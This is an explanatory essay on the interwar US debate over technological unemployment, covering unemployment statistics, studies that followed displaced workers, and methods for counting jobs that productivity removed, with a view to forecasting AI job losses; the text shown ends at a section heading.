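# The 1930s Debate over Technological Unemployment and Its Lessons for Forecasting AI Job Loss

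## How machines came to be blamed for unemployment

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by new machines or production methods. The phrase entered common use in the United States in 1928, when factories were producing far more goods than in 1919 with fewer workers. It stayed in use through the Great Depression, when about a quarter of the labor force had no work. From 1928 until 1941, economists, engineers, trade unions and government agencies argued over how much of the country's unemployment came from machines. Many of their arguments and several of their difficulties with evidence have returned in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs.

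The dispute began with statistics on how much an average worker produced, of which Americans had few usable ones until the mid-1920s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for labor data, began compiling them early in the decade but gave up in 1924 because it lacked money and trained staff. It resumed in 1926, after the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, decided to tie its wage demands to productivity. Four separate sets of productivity figures appeared between May and July 1927 (Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, 2010, *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*). In some industries, output per worker was rising while employment fell.

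Wolman (1929), in *Labor*, estimated that total manufacturing output grew by about 30 percent between 1919 and 1927, while factory employment fell by about 9 percent. Both dropped sharply in the slump of 1921. Output was back above its 1920 level within a year and kept rising, with brief pauses, but employment recovered only partly. According to Mills (1938), in *Employment Opportunities in Manufacturing Industries*, factory employment was still below its 1919 level at the peak of the boom in 1929.

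### The phrase and the slump

Officials and journalists had noticed that machines were displacing workers before anyone had a name for the problem. In a 1927 speech, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, Labor Secretary James J. Davis described bottle-making machinery that produced 41 times as much per worker as the old hand process. Davis believed that new industries had always taken in displaced workers in the long run, but he thought that new machines were now arriving faster than new industries. That October, *Victims of the Machine* (1927), an article in The New Republic, examined where former factory workers might have gone. Railroads, mines and farms were also shedding labor, and construction and shops seemed unlikely to have taken many workers, though the article acknowledged that nobody had reliable figures on unemployment.

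The phrase apparently first appeared in the same magazine on February 8, 1928, in an article by Sumner Slichter, a labor economist then at Cornell University. Katselidis and colleagues take this date from Gregory Woirol, a historian of the debate. The magazine's editors endorsed Slichter's view in an editorial reproduced in *The new industrial revolution and wages*, a book of the period. They attributed much of the current unemployment to "changing methods and increasing productivity in industry" rather than to the usual alternation of boom and depression. They also added that the "short run" in which displaced workers suffer might last for years, a point many later writers dropped.

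Less than three weeks later, the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". Its reporter wrote that "the finger of suspicion points to the machine". History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* quotes this line but judges the claim overstated. By November, Ebert (1928) was telling readers of the magazine *Labor Age*, in *Man vs Machine Enter the Mechanical Salesman*, that "technological unemployment" was the newly invented phrase for what machines were doing to workers.

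Official recognition came from the Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929), a group of public figures chaired by Herbert Hoover. The committee surveyed the American economy since 1922 and asked for continuing attention to "technological" unemployment as a problem distinct from the business cycle. It believed that the country had suffered little so far because hotels, restaurants, entertainment, insurance and other services had grown quickly enough to employ millions of people whom farms, mines and factories no longer needed. Mitchell (1929), in *A Review*, the closing chapter of the same survey, thought that only the phrase was new. Economists had discussed the problem since the 1820s, when David Ricardo admitted that machinery could reduce employment for a time. In Mitchell's reading, the nineteenth century had shown that labor-saving machinery created jobs overall, but he thought this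 was no comfort to the people who lost their jobs to it, some of whom never found another.

None of these writers was writing during a depression; unemployment in 1928 was ordinary for the decade. *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (Lebergott, 1957) shows how unemployment changed afterward.

| Year | Unemployed (millions) | Share of civilian labor force |
|---|---|---|
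| 1928 | 2.08 | 4.4% |
| 1929 | 1.55 | 3.2% |
| 1930 | 4.34 | 8.9% |
| 1931 | 8.02 | 15.9% |
| 1932 | 12.06 | 23.6% |
| 1933 | 12.83 | 24.9% |

Economists still dispute the unemployment figures for the later 1930s, mainly over how to count people in government relief jobs, but all versions show a clear rise up to 1933. Writers had begun blaming machines when about two million people were unemployed, so the explanation was already available when the number reached nearly thirteen million. The British economist John Maynard Keynes adopted the phrase "technological unemployment" in a well-known 1930 essay.

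### What people could count

Americans living through the slump did not have that table, because statisticians put the series together after the Second World War. The Census Bureau's *History of the Current Population Survey (CPS)* explains that the United States had no national unemployment insurance, and therefore no running register of people out of work, and that only some of the ten-yearly censuses had counted the jobless directly. A regular official count began only in 1940, when the Work Projects Administration, a federal relief agency, launched a monthly household survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that survey became today's Current Population Survey.

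Until then, estimates of unemployment varied widely. The US Department of Labor estimated that 1,874,050 people were unemployed in early 1928. The Labor Bureau, Inc., a private organization in New York City, put the number at 4 million, and *The new industrial revolution and wages* calls the official figure "absurd". Lebergott later compared the competing series for the decade. For 1926, they ranged from zero, according to the Brookmire forecasting service, to just over 2 million. Differences in coverage and definition explain some of the gap, but a reader at the time could find a series to support either answer to whether unemployment was rising.

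Federal employment figures also had two faults that made the loss of jobs look worse than it was. At the start of the 1920s they covered only manufacturing and the railroads. Retail and wholesale trade were added in July 1928, hotels that October and laundries in November 1930. Construction and many kinds of service jobs were still missing when a presidential committee reviewed the field in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931). The figures therefore tracked the industries that shed workers but barely covered those that might be hiring them. The committee said that no one had been able to find out, except by very broad estimates, how far growth elsewhere had made up for the drop in factory and railroad jobs after 1921. It also reported that statisticians who worked with the Bureau's index of factory employment thought it drifted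 too low over long periods.

The census of April 1930 counted 2,508,151 people who were out of a job, able to work and looking for a job. Adding those on layoff without pay brought the total to between 3 million and 3.35 million. The committee could estimate later unemployment only by applying the incomplete employment indexes to this single count.

### Jobs lost and jobs found

Four terms help distinguish the claims. *Displacement* is the loss of a job because a machine or method now does the work, whatever happens to the worker afterwards. *Absorption* is the re-employment of displaced workers, in the same industry or elsewhere. *Gross job loss* is the number of jobs removed over some period, and *net job loss* is that number minus the jobs created over the same period.

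Suppose a town's glassworks installs bottle machines and dismisses 300 glassblowers, while local garages and cinemas hire 250 people. The gross loss is 300 jobs and the net loss is 50. Both figures would be the same if the garages and cinemas hired only school-leavers and absorbed none of the glassblowers, so they don't measure how many glassblowers found work.

Mitchell's attempt to measure absorption in the 1920s has this problem. He estimated that 825,000 fewer people were at work in factories in 1927 than in 1920, while the number of unemployed people who looked to factory work for a living rose by only 240,000. He subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that 585,000 workers, or 71 percent of those displaced, had moved into other occupations. But 825,000 is a net figure, since expanding industries were hiring while others dismissed people, so the gross loss must have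 been larger. The 71 percent also comes from subtraction, and nobody had followed the workers to find out where they went. Mitchell warned that taking up a new occupation did not guarantee getting a job in it.

His figure for the whole economy, a rise in unemployment of more than 650,000 between 1920 and 1927, depends a good deal on ending the comparison in 1927, when business slowed. In Mitchell's own table, the unemployment rate barely changed between 1920 and 1926, from 5.1 to 5.2 percent, then rose to 6.3 percent in 1927.

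### Output, output per worker and employment

Much of the interwar argument rests on one piece of arithmetic:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

By definition, an industry's employment equals its output divided by its output per worker. If an industry makes 10,000 units a year and each worker makes 10, it employs 1,000 people. If output per worker then rises by 40 percent, to 14 units, the effect on employment depends on how much more the industry produces.

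| Growth in output | Units produced | Workers needed at 14 units each | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,000 | 857 | −14% |
| 40% | 14,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 60% | 16,000 | 1,143 | +14% |

Employment falls when output grows more slowly than output per worker, and rises when output grows faster. In American manufacturing between 1919 and 1927, output grew by 30 percent and output per worker by 43 percent. Dividing 1.30 by 1.43 gives 0.91, which matches Wolman's figure of a 9 percent fall in employment. In car making, output per worker also rose rapidly between 1914 and 1925, but output kept pace and the workforce did not shrink.

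The top row does not measure what machines did to jobs, partly because output per worker changes for many reasons besides machinery. Hours change, weak plants close, and managers keep more people than they need when orders are short. In 1927 Ford stopped producing cars for most of the second half of the year but kept many employees busy making parts. By Wolman's figures, output per worker in the car industry fell by almost 13 percent over two years, though no one had removed any machines.

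The other reason is that output and output per worker affect each other. A machine that reduces the number of workers needed per unit may also let a firm cut its price and sell more units. Slow growth in output may instead come from a general fall in spending, which eliminates jobs even if production methods don't change. If output falls 30 percent and output per worker stays the same, the number of workers also falls 30 percent. Dividing output by output per worker gives the correct number of workers in each case, so the result cannot be used to tell which case occurred.

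### One finding, opposite verdicts

The people in this argument were not always disputing the same claim, so better statistics would not have ended it. Küsters and Schneider (*What is Technological Unemployment*, 2025) examined how economists have used the term, including all 153 articles that mention it in twelve leading economics journals, and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies the term to particular types of worker whose skills a new method makes redundant, and adds that overall unemployment need not rise. A much-cited 2002 article by Fabien Postel-Vinay treats it as an effect of technical change on the overall level of unemployment.

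For example, suppose that all 300 glassblowers lose their jobs to the bottle machine, that each finds other work within eighteen months, and that the national unemployment rate never moves. This is technological unemployment by the dictionary's definition but not by Postel-Vinay's. The answer also depends on duration, since a writer who reserves the term for permanent joblessness would count no cases, while one who includes any spell out of work would count 300. Küsters and Schneider recommend that anyone using the term state both the scale and the duration they have in mind.

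Interwar writers talked past each other because they meant different things by "technological unemployment". The economist Paul Douglas agreed in 1930 that machines put people out of work, but he insisted that, strictly speaking, there was no such thing as technological unemployment. He meant that the economy would re-employ these people in the long run. In *The Decline of American Capitalism*, the Marxist writer Lewis Corey distinguished two senses of the phrase: workers whom machines had deprived of jobs or skills, and the part of rising unemployment that came from greater efficiency rather than from a fall in production.

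Whether particular workers lost their jobs to machines is a separate question from whether total employment fell. Almost everyone in the debate, including Mitchell and Douglas, agreed that some workers did lose their jobs to machines, and payroll records and interviews can show how those workers fared. Measuring total employment requires a count covering every industry, including new ones. Total employment appears not to have fallen in the 1920s. Mitchell estimated that expanding businesses outside farming had created jobs for perhaps four and a half million additional wage earners by 1927, though the number of people seeking work grew by more.

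Whether machines caused the Depression is much harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened to employment without the new technology. Ewan Clague, an economist who wrote a memorandum for the 1931 Bureau of Labor Statistics report, thought it "foolhardy" even to begin a study of technological unemployment while so many people were out of work for seasonal and cyclical reasons. He also saw that one cause could hide another. A firm might install machinery during a boom, keep its surplus workers while orders were good, and dismiss them in the slump, so that the slump alone seemed to have caused the layoffs. The economist Hans Neisser (1942) believed that the public vastly exaggerated the amount of technological unemployment, but he did not accept the unemployment figures as proof of his own view. He argued that the figures could neither confirm nor refute a theory about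 machines until an investigator had held the other influences on employment constant.

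## Following laid-off workers, 1928 to 1931

Researchers could not tell from national statistics whether machines had reduced total employment, but they could find the people a factory had dismissed and ask what had happened to them. Isador Lubin, an economist at the Brookings Institution's Institute of Economics in Washington, did this for factory workers in Baltimore, Chicago and Worcester, Massachusetts, in *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry* (1929). Robert J. Myers of the University of Chicago traced cutters, the skilled workers who cut cloth for garments, after they lost their jobs in Chicago's clothing industry, and published his article in the *Journal of Political Economy* in August 1929. Clague and Couper (1931), in *The Readjustment of Workers Displaced by Plant Shutdowns*, followed the workforces of two rubber factories in Hartford and New Haven, Connecticut.

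Ewan Clague also reviewed all three studies in his memorandum for the 1931 Bureau of Labor Statistics report, and called them the direct approach to technological unemployment. The indirect approach was to measure output per man-hour (production divided by hours worked) and assume that when it rose, at least some workers would lose their jobs. Clague thought this showed only how many people might lose their jobs. Tire makers, like car makers, had greatly raised output per man-hour by 1925 without employing fewer workers.

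In the direct approach, a researcher first established why an employer had laid off a group of workers, then looked for those workers. Clague did not think it was enough to ask unemployed people why they had lost their jobs, because a worker was "a very poor judge of the reasons for his lay-off". Lists from employment offices and charities had a similar weakness because they seldom separated one cause of unemployment from another.

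| Study | Workers | When they lost their jobs | When they looked for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubin | 754, from many industries | 1928 | Mostly before the slump |
| Myers | More than 500 clothing cutters | 1922–1926 | Mostly before the slump |
| Clague and Couper | About 1,200 rubber workers, men and women | 1929 | As the slump began |

### Job searches before the slump

The American Federation of Labor summarized Lubin's results for Congress in a statement printed in *Unemployment in the United States*, a volume of testimony. Of the workers who had found new jobs, only 11.5 percent had done so in less than a month. More than 60 percent had been out of work for over three months, and 32 percent for six months or more. These figures imply an average wait of at least about three months. National unemployment was still low in 1928, so the Depression cannot explain these delays.

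Most of the new jobs were in different lines of work. Fewer than a tenth of the dismissed workers got their old jobs back, and only a third of those who found work stayed in the same industry. For 54 percent, the layoff meant a complete change of work. Clothing cutters became gas station attendants, warehouse watchmen and clerks in meat markets. A skilled lathe operator took a job running a mixer in a cement brick plant, and a welding machine operator became a farm hand. Fewer than a third of the workers found any temporary job during their search, and most of them lived on their savings.

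Among the men who found work, 48 percent took lower pay. The union did not mention that the other 52 percent must have earned at least as much as before. The 48 percent figure also does not measure the size of the cuts, since a man who lost a dollar a week would count the same as one who lost half his wages. Age made a large difference, and according to the union few men over 45 found work at all.

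The union's summary omits how many of the 754 had found any job by the time of the survey. Its figures on waiting time cover only the people whose search had ended. Suppose that 60 of 100 dismissed workers find jobs after an average of four months, while the other 40 are still looking after eight months. The average for all 100 is already 5.6 months, and it will keep rising until the last of them finds a job or gives up.

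The percentages may not all share the same base, either. The union reported that 35 people, or 5 percent, had been out of work for a year. Thirty-five is about 5 percent of the entire sample of 754, although the passage began with only those who had found work. This makes the survey a poor source for an overall re-employment rate, but it doesn't undermine the main finding, since most of the successful searches still took more than three months.

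Myers's study covered a narrower group over a longer period. Everyone in it came from one highly skilled trade in one city, so differences between industries could not confuse the results. The first of these cutters lost their jobs in 1922, seven years before the article appeared, which gave Myers time to observe more than a first temporary job. But after so long, any interviews would rely on people's memories of dates and wages from years earlier. Skilled cutters also cannot represent factory labor in general, because they had more to lose than unskilled workers when they changed trades, and their old wages were harder for a new job to match.

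Some of the cutters had received a dismissal wage, a payment from the employer to workers it laid off. These payments make any figure for time out of work harder to interpret, because a man with several weeks' pay in hand can afford to refuse the first bad offer. He might therefore search longer and end up with a higher wage. Clague considered evidence on these payments valuable because employers had rarely tried them and he expected the practice to spread.

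### Two factories close in Connecticut

Clague and Couper recorded whether laid-off workers moved away, how long they waited for a first job and how long that job lasted. They also measured the total time lost during the survey, who was unemployed at the end of it, the quality of the new jobs and the change in annual income. These details help distinguish a first job from steady work. Someone who found work in four weeks, lost it six weeks later and then spent five months looking again would appear to have been quickly re-employed in a study that stopped at the first job. Annual income reflects both the lower wage and the weeks without pay.

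Both factories closed in 1929. Unemployment rose steeply the next year, so many of the rubber workers were competing for jobs with people who had lost theirs in the slump. Their time out of work therefore reflects both the closures and the downturn, and it would be wrong to average it with Lubin's figures because the two groups faced different job markets. Clague, Couper and Bakke republished the study as a book, *After the shutdown* (1934), with a second part on how former workers of the L. Candee company fared in the Depression.

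Studying everyone from a closed plant did avoid one source of bias. Clague observed that a factory cutting staff to become more efficient would probably first dismiss the workers who were least efficient, least adaptable and hardest to manage. Those workers might have trouble finding jobs whatever the reason for their dismissal, so a study that followed them would partly measure how the employer had chosen them. When a whole plant closes, the good workers lose their jobs along with the bad ones. Lubin's survey, which followed workers laid off because of technical improvements, was more open to this bias than the Connecticut study.

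Plant closures are weak evidence of technological unemployment because their cause is often unclear. The *Index to Volume 29* (1929) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly journal records that the Hartford Rubber Company moved its plant to Detroit and paid a "wage termination bonus". This was apparently the Hartford closure in the study. If so, the jobs had moved to another city, and the closure does not by itself show that machines had replaced the workers. Clague could still include such cases because his memorandum used "technological unemployment" for all long-term causes of job loss, including falling demand for a product and the movement of industries between regions. Under a definition limited to machines and methods, the move to Detroit would count only if new methods were the reason for it.

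Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook job losses that a machine caused. In the memorandum for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Clague described a firm that has not bought a new machine for years and closes because it cannot compete with a more efficient rival. Its owners would give a financial reason for closing, though the underlying cause might have been a machine somewhere else. The rival could even be hiring at the time, so a researcher who looked only at the plant that installed the machine would miss the jobs lost at another company, perhaps thousands of miles away.

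### The workers nobody found

Investigators located 92 percent of the workers in New Haven but only about half in Hartford. Clague warned that the missing Hartford workers might have had very different experiences from the others. If, for example, 60 percent of the workers found in each city had new jobs, the share among all the workers could range from about 55 to 63 percent in New Haven and from about 30 to 80 percent in Hartford, depending on how many of the missing workers had jobs.

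| Share of workers found | Lowest possible share with jobs | Highest possible share with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 55% | 63% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |

The New Haven range is narrow enough to be useful. In Hartford, the same result among the workers who were found could mean that most of the workforce was still unemployed or that four-fifths of it had jobs.

The direction of the error is hard to guess. People who left town for good jobs and people who lost their homes would both be hard to find. Omitting the first group would make the outcome look worse than it was, while omitting the second would make it look better. The error most affects the count of workers who moved elsewhere, because moving itself makes people harder to find.

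Clague also questioned the choice of cases. Direct studies took so much time and money that only a few were possible, and he thought investigators would be tempted to pick unusual closures because they were more interesting. He considered it "exceedingly dangerous to generalize" from a few special cases. Three studies from a handful of cities could show that re-employment was sometimes slow, but they could not give a national average.

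### Compared with whom?

None of the three studies had a comparison group of similar people to show what would have happened under other circumstances, and better tracing would not have fixed this. Dismissed workers often took months to find a job, but perhaps anyone who lost a job in those cities would have taken as long.

Suppose a machine replaces 100 metalworkers who each earned $30 a week. Six months later, 60 of them have jobs, which pay $26 a week on average. A researcher finds another 100 metalworkers of similar age and skill in the same city. They earned the same wage and lost their jobs in the same month, but they were laid off because their employer had lost a large order. The table gives two possible outcomes for this second group.

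| Group | Working after six months | Average weekly pay in new job |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a machine | 60 | $26 |
| Lost order, outcome A | 58 | $26 |
| Lost order, outcome B | 85 | $29 |

Under outcome A, the workers replaced by a machine did about as well as the others. Their long searches and lower pay would reflect what usually happened to people who lost a job in that city at that time. Under outcome B, they did worse than the others, with 25 fewer working and those who had jobs earning $3 a week less. This would suggest that being replaced by a machine did further harm, perhaps because the machine made their skill worthless to other employers too. Lubin, Myers, and Clague and Couper had data only for the top row of the table, which is the same under both outcomes.

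Even under Outcome A, the machine would have put 100 people out of work. To measure that loss, the researcher needs to compare them with similar metalworkers whose employers kept them on. Comparing two groups of laid-off workers shows only whether losing a job to a machine is worse than losing it for another reason. If 96 of every 100 workers who were kept on had jobs six months later, at $31 a week, then the layoff left 36 fewer people in work and reduced the weekly pay of those who found work again by $5.

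For the Connecticut workers, a comparison group would also have helped to separate the effects of the closures from those of the Depression. People who lost other jobs in the same towns in 1929 faced the same slump, so the slump could not have explained any difference between the groups. Economists eventually made such comparisons, including for telephone operators replaced by automatic switchboards.

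However, comparing individuals would not have shown what happened to total employment. A displaced cutter who found work at a gas station counts as re-employed even if he took a job that a school-leaver would otherwise have had.

### What each side made of the results

The American Federation of Labor's statement in *Unemployment in the United States* accepted that technical progress brought more goods at lower prices, but complained that individual wage earners had borne the social costs. The federation wanted shorter working hours, higher wages, a system of federal employment agencies, and vocational guidance for people whose crafts had disappeared. It did not use Lubin's survey to argue against machinery. The survey supported its demands well, because workers who spent months looking for a job and then had to learn another trade could clearly benefit from an employment agency and some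 guidance.

The union also used the survey to make a larger claim that the data could not support. Elsewhere in the statement in *Unemployment in the United States*, it calculated that factories had 585,000 fewer jobs in 1929 than in 1919, while population growth had added over five and a half million people who wanted wage work, so the country needed more than six million new jobs. The union argued that newer lines of work, such as garages, beauty parlors and hotels, could not supply enough of them, because only 15 percent of the 754 workers had found jobs there. But that figure covers only one group of dismissed factory workers. The newer businesses could have been hiring many young people, or people from farms, without taking on many former factory hands.

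Economists who were less worried could accept Lubin's figures without changing their minds. According to Katselidis and colleagues, most economists of the time believed that new technology displaced only a few workers, mainly older ones, and that the economy would eventually absorb them into other jobs. By that standard, a lathe operator who ended up in a brick plant had been absorbed, however little he liked the job. Slichter argued in 1929 that employment in farming, mining, railroads and manufacturing had stagnated or fallen partly because the public did not want to spend more on those industries' products as labor became more productive. He suspected that such shifts in demand caused more unemployment than machinery did. If he was right, investigators who followed only workers displaced by machines would miss most of the unemployed.

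Clague thought that the direct studies did answer one argument, Douglas's claim that technological unemployment disappears in the long run. He asked how long the long run was. If machines keep displacing people, some will always be between jobs, even if every one of them eventually finds work:

number out of work = number displaced each month × average months out of work

Suppose that machines displace 50,000 people a month and that each spends six months looking for a job. Then 300,000 people are unemployed at any given time, even though each of them eventually finds work. With the minimum average of three months implied by Lubin's figures, the number would be 150,000. This argument assumes that displaced workers find new openings rather than take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. Estimating the actual number would also require a national figure for monthly displacement,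 which none of these studies could provide.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics report, the presidential committee that had commissioned Clague's memorandum unanimously recommended that the federal government make studies of laid-off workers a continuing responsibility. The committee wanted investigators to trace samples of permanently displaced workers and measure how long they were out of work, how much income they lost and whether their new jobs required less skill. It asked for an extra $200,000 for this work and better employment statistics, with $50,000 available at once. Clague favored many small local studies by cities and universities. Later in the decade, federal investigators collected work histories on a much larger scale.

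## Counting the jobs that rising productivity removed

The three studies of laid-off workers together covered about 2,500 people, so anyone who wanted a national figure had to calculate it from total output and employment. The American Federation of Labor calculated its figure of 585,000 lost factory jobs this way. Its president, William Green, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 1930 that factories had produced 42 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919, and that increasing production "actually took away 585,000 jobs". Mitchell also gave a figure of 585,000, but his was for workers who had moved into other occupations, whereas the federation's was the fall in factory employment.

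Green also read out a list of machines, which appears in *Unemployment in the United States*. In shoemaking, 100 machines had replaced 25,000 men. One man could make 32,000 razor blades in the time it had taken to make 500 in 1913. In 1918, a worker made 40 light bulbs a day. A machine introduced the next year made 73,000 in 24 hours and put 992 men out of work. When a congressman asked whether he would suppress inventions like this one, Green replied, "Certainly not".

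The light bulb figures are inconsistent. At 40 bulbs a day per person, making 73,000 bulbs in a day would take 1,825 people, not 992. The union's written statement in *Unemployment in the United States* cites only the *Magazine of Wall Street* for these figures. Even a correct ratio covers only one step in making a product. Estimating the number of jobs removed also requires knowing how many people did that step, how many factories bought the machine and whether sales grew.

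Fabricant (1941) later measured the whole shoe industry in *The Relation Between Factory Employment and Output Since 1899*. Between 1899 and 1937, the industry's output rose by 87 percent and its workforce by 52 percent, so the number of workers per unit of output fell by only 19 percent. If shoe workers' hours fell by a third, as factory hours generally did, the labor time needed to make a pair of shoes fell by a little under half. That was a large saving, but far less than 250 men for every machine. Two years after Green's testimony, the Technocracy movement publicized similar ratios of men to machines.

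### Two counts of the same decade

*Employment Opportunities in Manufacturing Industries of the United States* (Mills, 1938) examined the same ten years using a sample of industries that employed almost half of all factory wage earners. Like the union, Mills found that output had grown 42 percent, but the number of wage earners in his sample had risen slightly.

| Source, 1919 to 1929 | Output | Wage earners | Output per wage earner |
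|---|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Labor | +42% | −7% | +53% |
| Mills's sample | +42% | +0.4% | +41% |
| Calculated from Fabricant's indexes | +64% | −0.5% | +65% |

The full census of manufactures, which Mills also reports, counted 9,000,000 wage earners in 1919 and 8,839,000 in 1929. That is a loss of 161,000, or 1.8 percent, compared with the union's figure of 585,000. Factories also gained 20,000 salaried workers.

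Roughly three-quarters of the disagreement comes from the 1929 figure. The union told Congress how many workers factories had added in each decade since 1899, and those gains imply about 9.1 million wage earners in 1919, about 97,000 more than in Mills's table. Subtracting 585,000 leaves about 8.5 million in 1929, 327,000 below the census count.

Green could not have used the 1929 census, because its results came out after he testified. The US Department of Labor reported them in its monthly journal that December. A footnote to the union's statement in *Unemployment in the United States* cites the Federal Reserve Board and the census. The union probably took the 1919 census and updated its figures with a monthly employment index, such as the revised one in the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1929). The Bureau of Labor Statistics later replaced its own factory index, which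 was suspected of drifting too low, with the figures in *Revised Indexes of Factory Employment and Pay Rolls 1919 to 1933* (Talbert and Olenin, 1935).

An error in the employment figure also distorts output per worker. Even so, the union's estimate that output per worker grew 53 percent was closer to Fabricant's later figure than Mills's 41 percent was. Mills had warned that his sample left out many new industries and that total output had certainly grown faster than his index. The union exaggerated the loss of jobs and, if Fabricant's broader index is right, underestimated the growth in productivity.

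### The choice of 1919

Any comparison that starts in 1919 begins with factory employment still raised by the war. According to *Employment in Manufacturing, 1899-1939* (Fabricant, 1942), war orders lifted factory employment to a peak in 1917–18 that it did not pass until 1941. By 1919 factories were quickly returning to civilian production, but they still employed far more people than before the war. Mills's census figures give very different results for other starting years.

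| Starting year | Wage earners | Change by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 9,000,000 | −161,000 (−1.8%) |
| 1921 | 6,947,000 | +1,892,000 (+27.2%) |
| 1923 | 8,778,000 | +61,000 (+0.7%) |
| 1925 | 8,384,000 | +455,000 (+5.4%) |
| 1927 | 8,350,000 | +489,000 (+5.9%) |

Starting in 1921 is no better than starting in 1919, because 1921 was the bottom of a slump. The fairest comparison is probably between 1923 and 1929, since business was good in both years. Mills used it to check his result. In his sample, output grew by 18 percent between those years, while the number of wage earners fell by 3 percent and hours worked fell by 4 percent. In the full census, the number of wage earners rose by less than 1 percent.

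Factories stopped adding jobs in the 1920s regardless of which starting year and source are used, but whether they lost jobs depends on that choice. Factory employment had nearly doubled between 1899 and 1919. It was about the same in 1929 as in 1919, while the population grew by 16 percent. Young people and immigrants who would once have gone into factories had to look for work elsewhere, even if no factory dismissed anyone.

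Green's explanation of the loss was weaker than his figures. He blamed increasing production, which on its own adds jobs. Rising output per worker did not always reduce employment either. Mills compared 54 industries in 1914 and 1929 and found that output per worker rose in 53 of them. Employment grew in 31 of those industries and shrank in 22. In the remaining industry, organ making, both output per worker and employment fell. Factories producing capital equipment raised output per worker by 67 percent and still employed 45 percent more workers, because their output more than doubled.

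### Splitting the change in two

In a December 1932 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, David Weintraub tried to estimate how many jobs rising productivity had removed and how many growing output had restored. He divided each year's change in employment into a part due to efficiency and a part due to output, then added up the results.

*Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome, 1934) illustrates the calculation with an invented example. An industry makes 1,000 units in 1927 with 100 workers, or 10 units each. In 1928 it makes 2,000 units, which would take 200 workers at the 1927 rate, so the growth in output has added a need for 100 workers. But the industry still employs only 100 people, so the rise in output per worker has removed the need for the other 100. The calculation for 1929 follows the same steps, using the 1928 rate of 20 units per worker.

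| | 1927 | 1928 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Workers needed at the previous year's rate | – | 200 | 300 |
| Workers actually employed | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Jobs added by output | – | +100 | +200 |
| Jobs removed by productivity | – | −100 | −150 |

Over the two years, rising productivity "displaced" 250 workers and rising output "absorbed" 300. The industry never employed more than 150 people, so most of the 250 jobs never existed, and it could have avoided dismissing anyone. Jerome called this *constructive displacement*, meaning the extra workers an industry would have needed if output per worker had not risen. The Bell telephone system, for example, employed about 25,500 more operators in 1930 than in 1921. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that it would have needed another 69,421 at the 1921 rate of calls per operator.

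Weintraub estimated that greater efficiency displaced 2,832,000 manufacturing workers between 1920 and 1929 and that higher output absorbed 2,416,000, leaving a net loss of 416,000 jobs. Corey reprinted the yearly figures, so readers can also calculate totals from other starting years.

| Starting year, compared with 1929 | Removed by efficiency | Added by output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2,832,000 | 2,416,000 | −416,000 |
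| 1921 | 2,669,000 | 4,461,000 | +1,792,000 |
| 1923 | 1,551,000 | 1,352,000 | −199,000 |
| 1925 | 780,000 | 988,000 | +208,000 |

A third of Weintraub's displacement total, 935,000 jobs, comes from 1922. Factories are unlikely to have installed enough machines to displace that many workers in the first year after a slump. Output per worker usually jumps in a recovery because firms use their workers and equipment more fully, and Mills noticed the same jump in his own series between 1921 and 1923. Weintraub's calculation counts the whole jump as displacement by efficiency. His employment series also appears to run lower than the census, which shows a small gain in factory jobs between 1923 and 1929 where his series shows a loss of 199,000.

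Like any measure based on output per worker, the calculation cannot separate the effect of machines on productivity from that of other causes. Jerome's list of other causes included mergers, better chemical processes, improved management, and more skilled or harder-working employees.

Weintraub calculated a net loss of 1,003,000 jobs in factories, railroads and coal mines together. Corey treated this total as a count of people, writing that higher productivity had "permanently displaced" that many workers. In Weintraub's table, however, 147,000 of the losses came from falling output on the railroads and in the mines. Corey anticipated this objection, arguing that trucks, electricity and more efficient furnaces had caused the fall in output, so the losses were still technological. That argument is reasonable, but it requires evidence from outside the table. The table also could not show that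 anyone's loss was permanent, because it does not track individuals from one year to the next.

### Four answers from one set of figures

The displacement total depends on the formula as well as the starting year. Jerome set out four formulas, two that compare the first and last years directly and two that add up yearly changes. Within each pair, one applies the saving in labor per unit to the later output and the other to the earlier output. He tried all four on his invented industry and on data from six large tire plants for 1922 to 1929.

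| Comparison | Output used | Invented industry | Tire making |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year with last | Last year's | 450 | 35,888 |
| First year with last | First year's | 75 | 13,215 |
| Year by year | Current year's | 250 | 23,826 |
| Year by year | Previous year's | 100 | 20,684 |

All of these figures are arithmetically correct. The top figure is how many more workers the 1929 output would have needed with 1922 methods. The next is how many fewer workers could have made the 1922 output with 1929 methods. The two are far apart because tire output grew so much. Jerome usually preferred to add up yearly changes and use the current year's output, since over a long period higher productivity is partly a cause of higher output and partly a result of it.

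This dependence is a problem for all four versions because they take output as given. Fabricant's example was the cigar industry, which produced 20 percent fewer cigars in 1937 than in 1929 and employed 33 percent fewer people, while output per man-hour rose by 66 percent. A formula would attribute part of the job loss to productivity. But Fabricant asked whether sales and employment might have fallen even further without machines and lower prices. He concluded that existing statistics could scarcely be used to estimate how much of total unemployment was technological. Across 50 industries, those that reduced labor per unit the most tended to increase output the most, and they also did slightly better on employment.

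Weintraub's calculation is still useful for showing how fast output had to grow to keep factory employment steady. He estimated that, outside recessions, absorption took about a year and a half. Jerome pointed out that this was the time until factories employed as many workers as before, not necessarily the same people. The estimate therefore can't be compared with the months that Lubin's workers spent looking for a job.

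Weintraub's result for manufacturing is also a net figure. Mills had tried to get closer to the gross loss by adding up employment declines in individual industries. Between 1923 and 1929, about 49 of every 1,000 factory workers had to leave their industry in an average two-year period, compared with 21 in a five-year period before the war. The increase is better evidence of growing disruption than the net loss, although some of it may come from measuring more often, because a two-year interval picks up temporary dips that a five-year interval would miss.

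### What Jerome found in the factories

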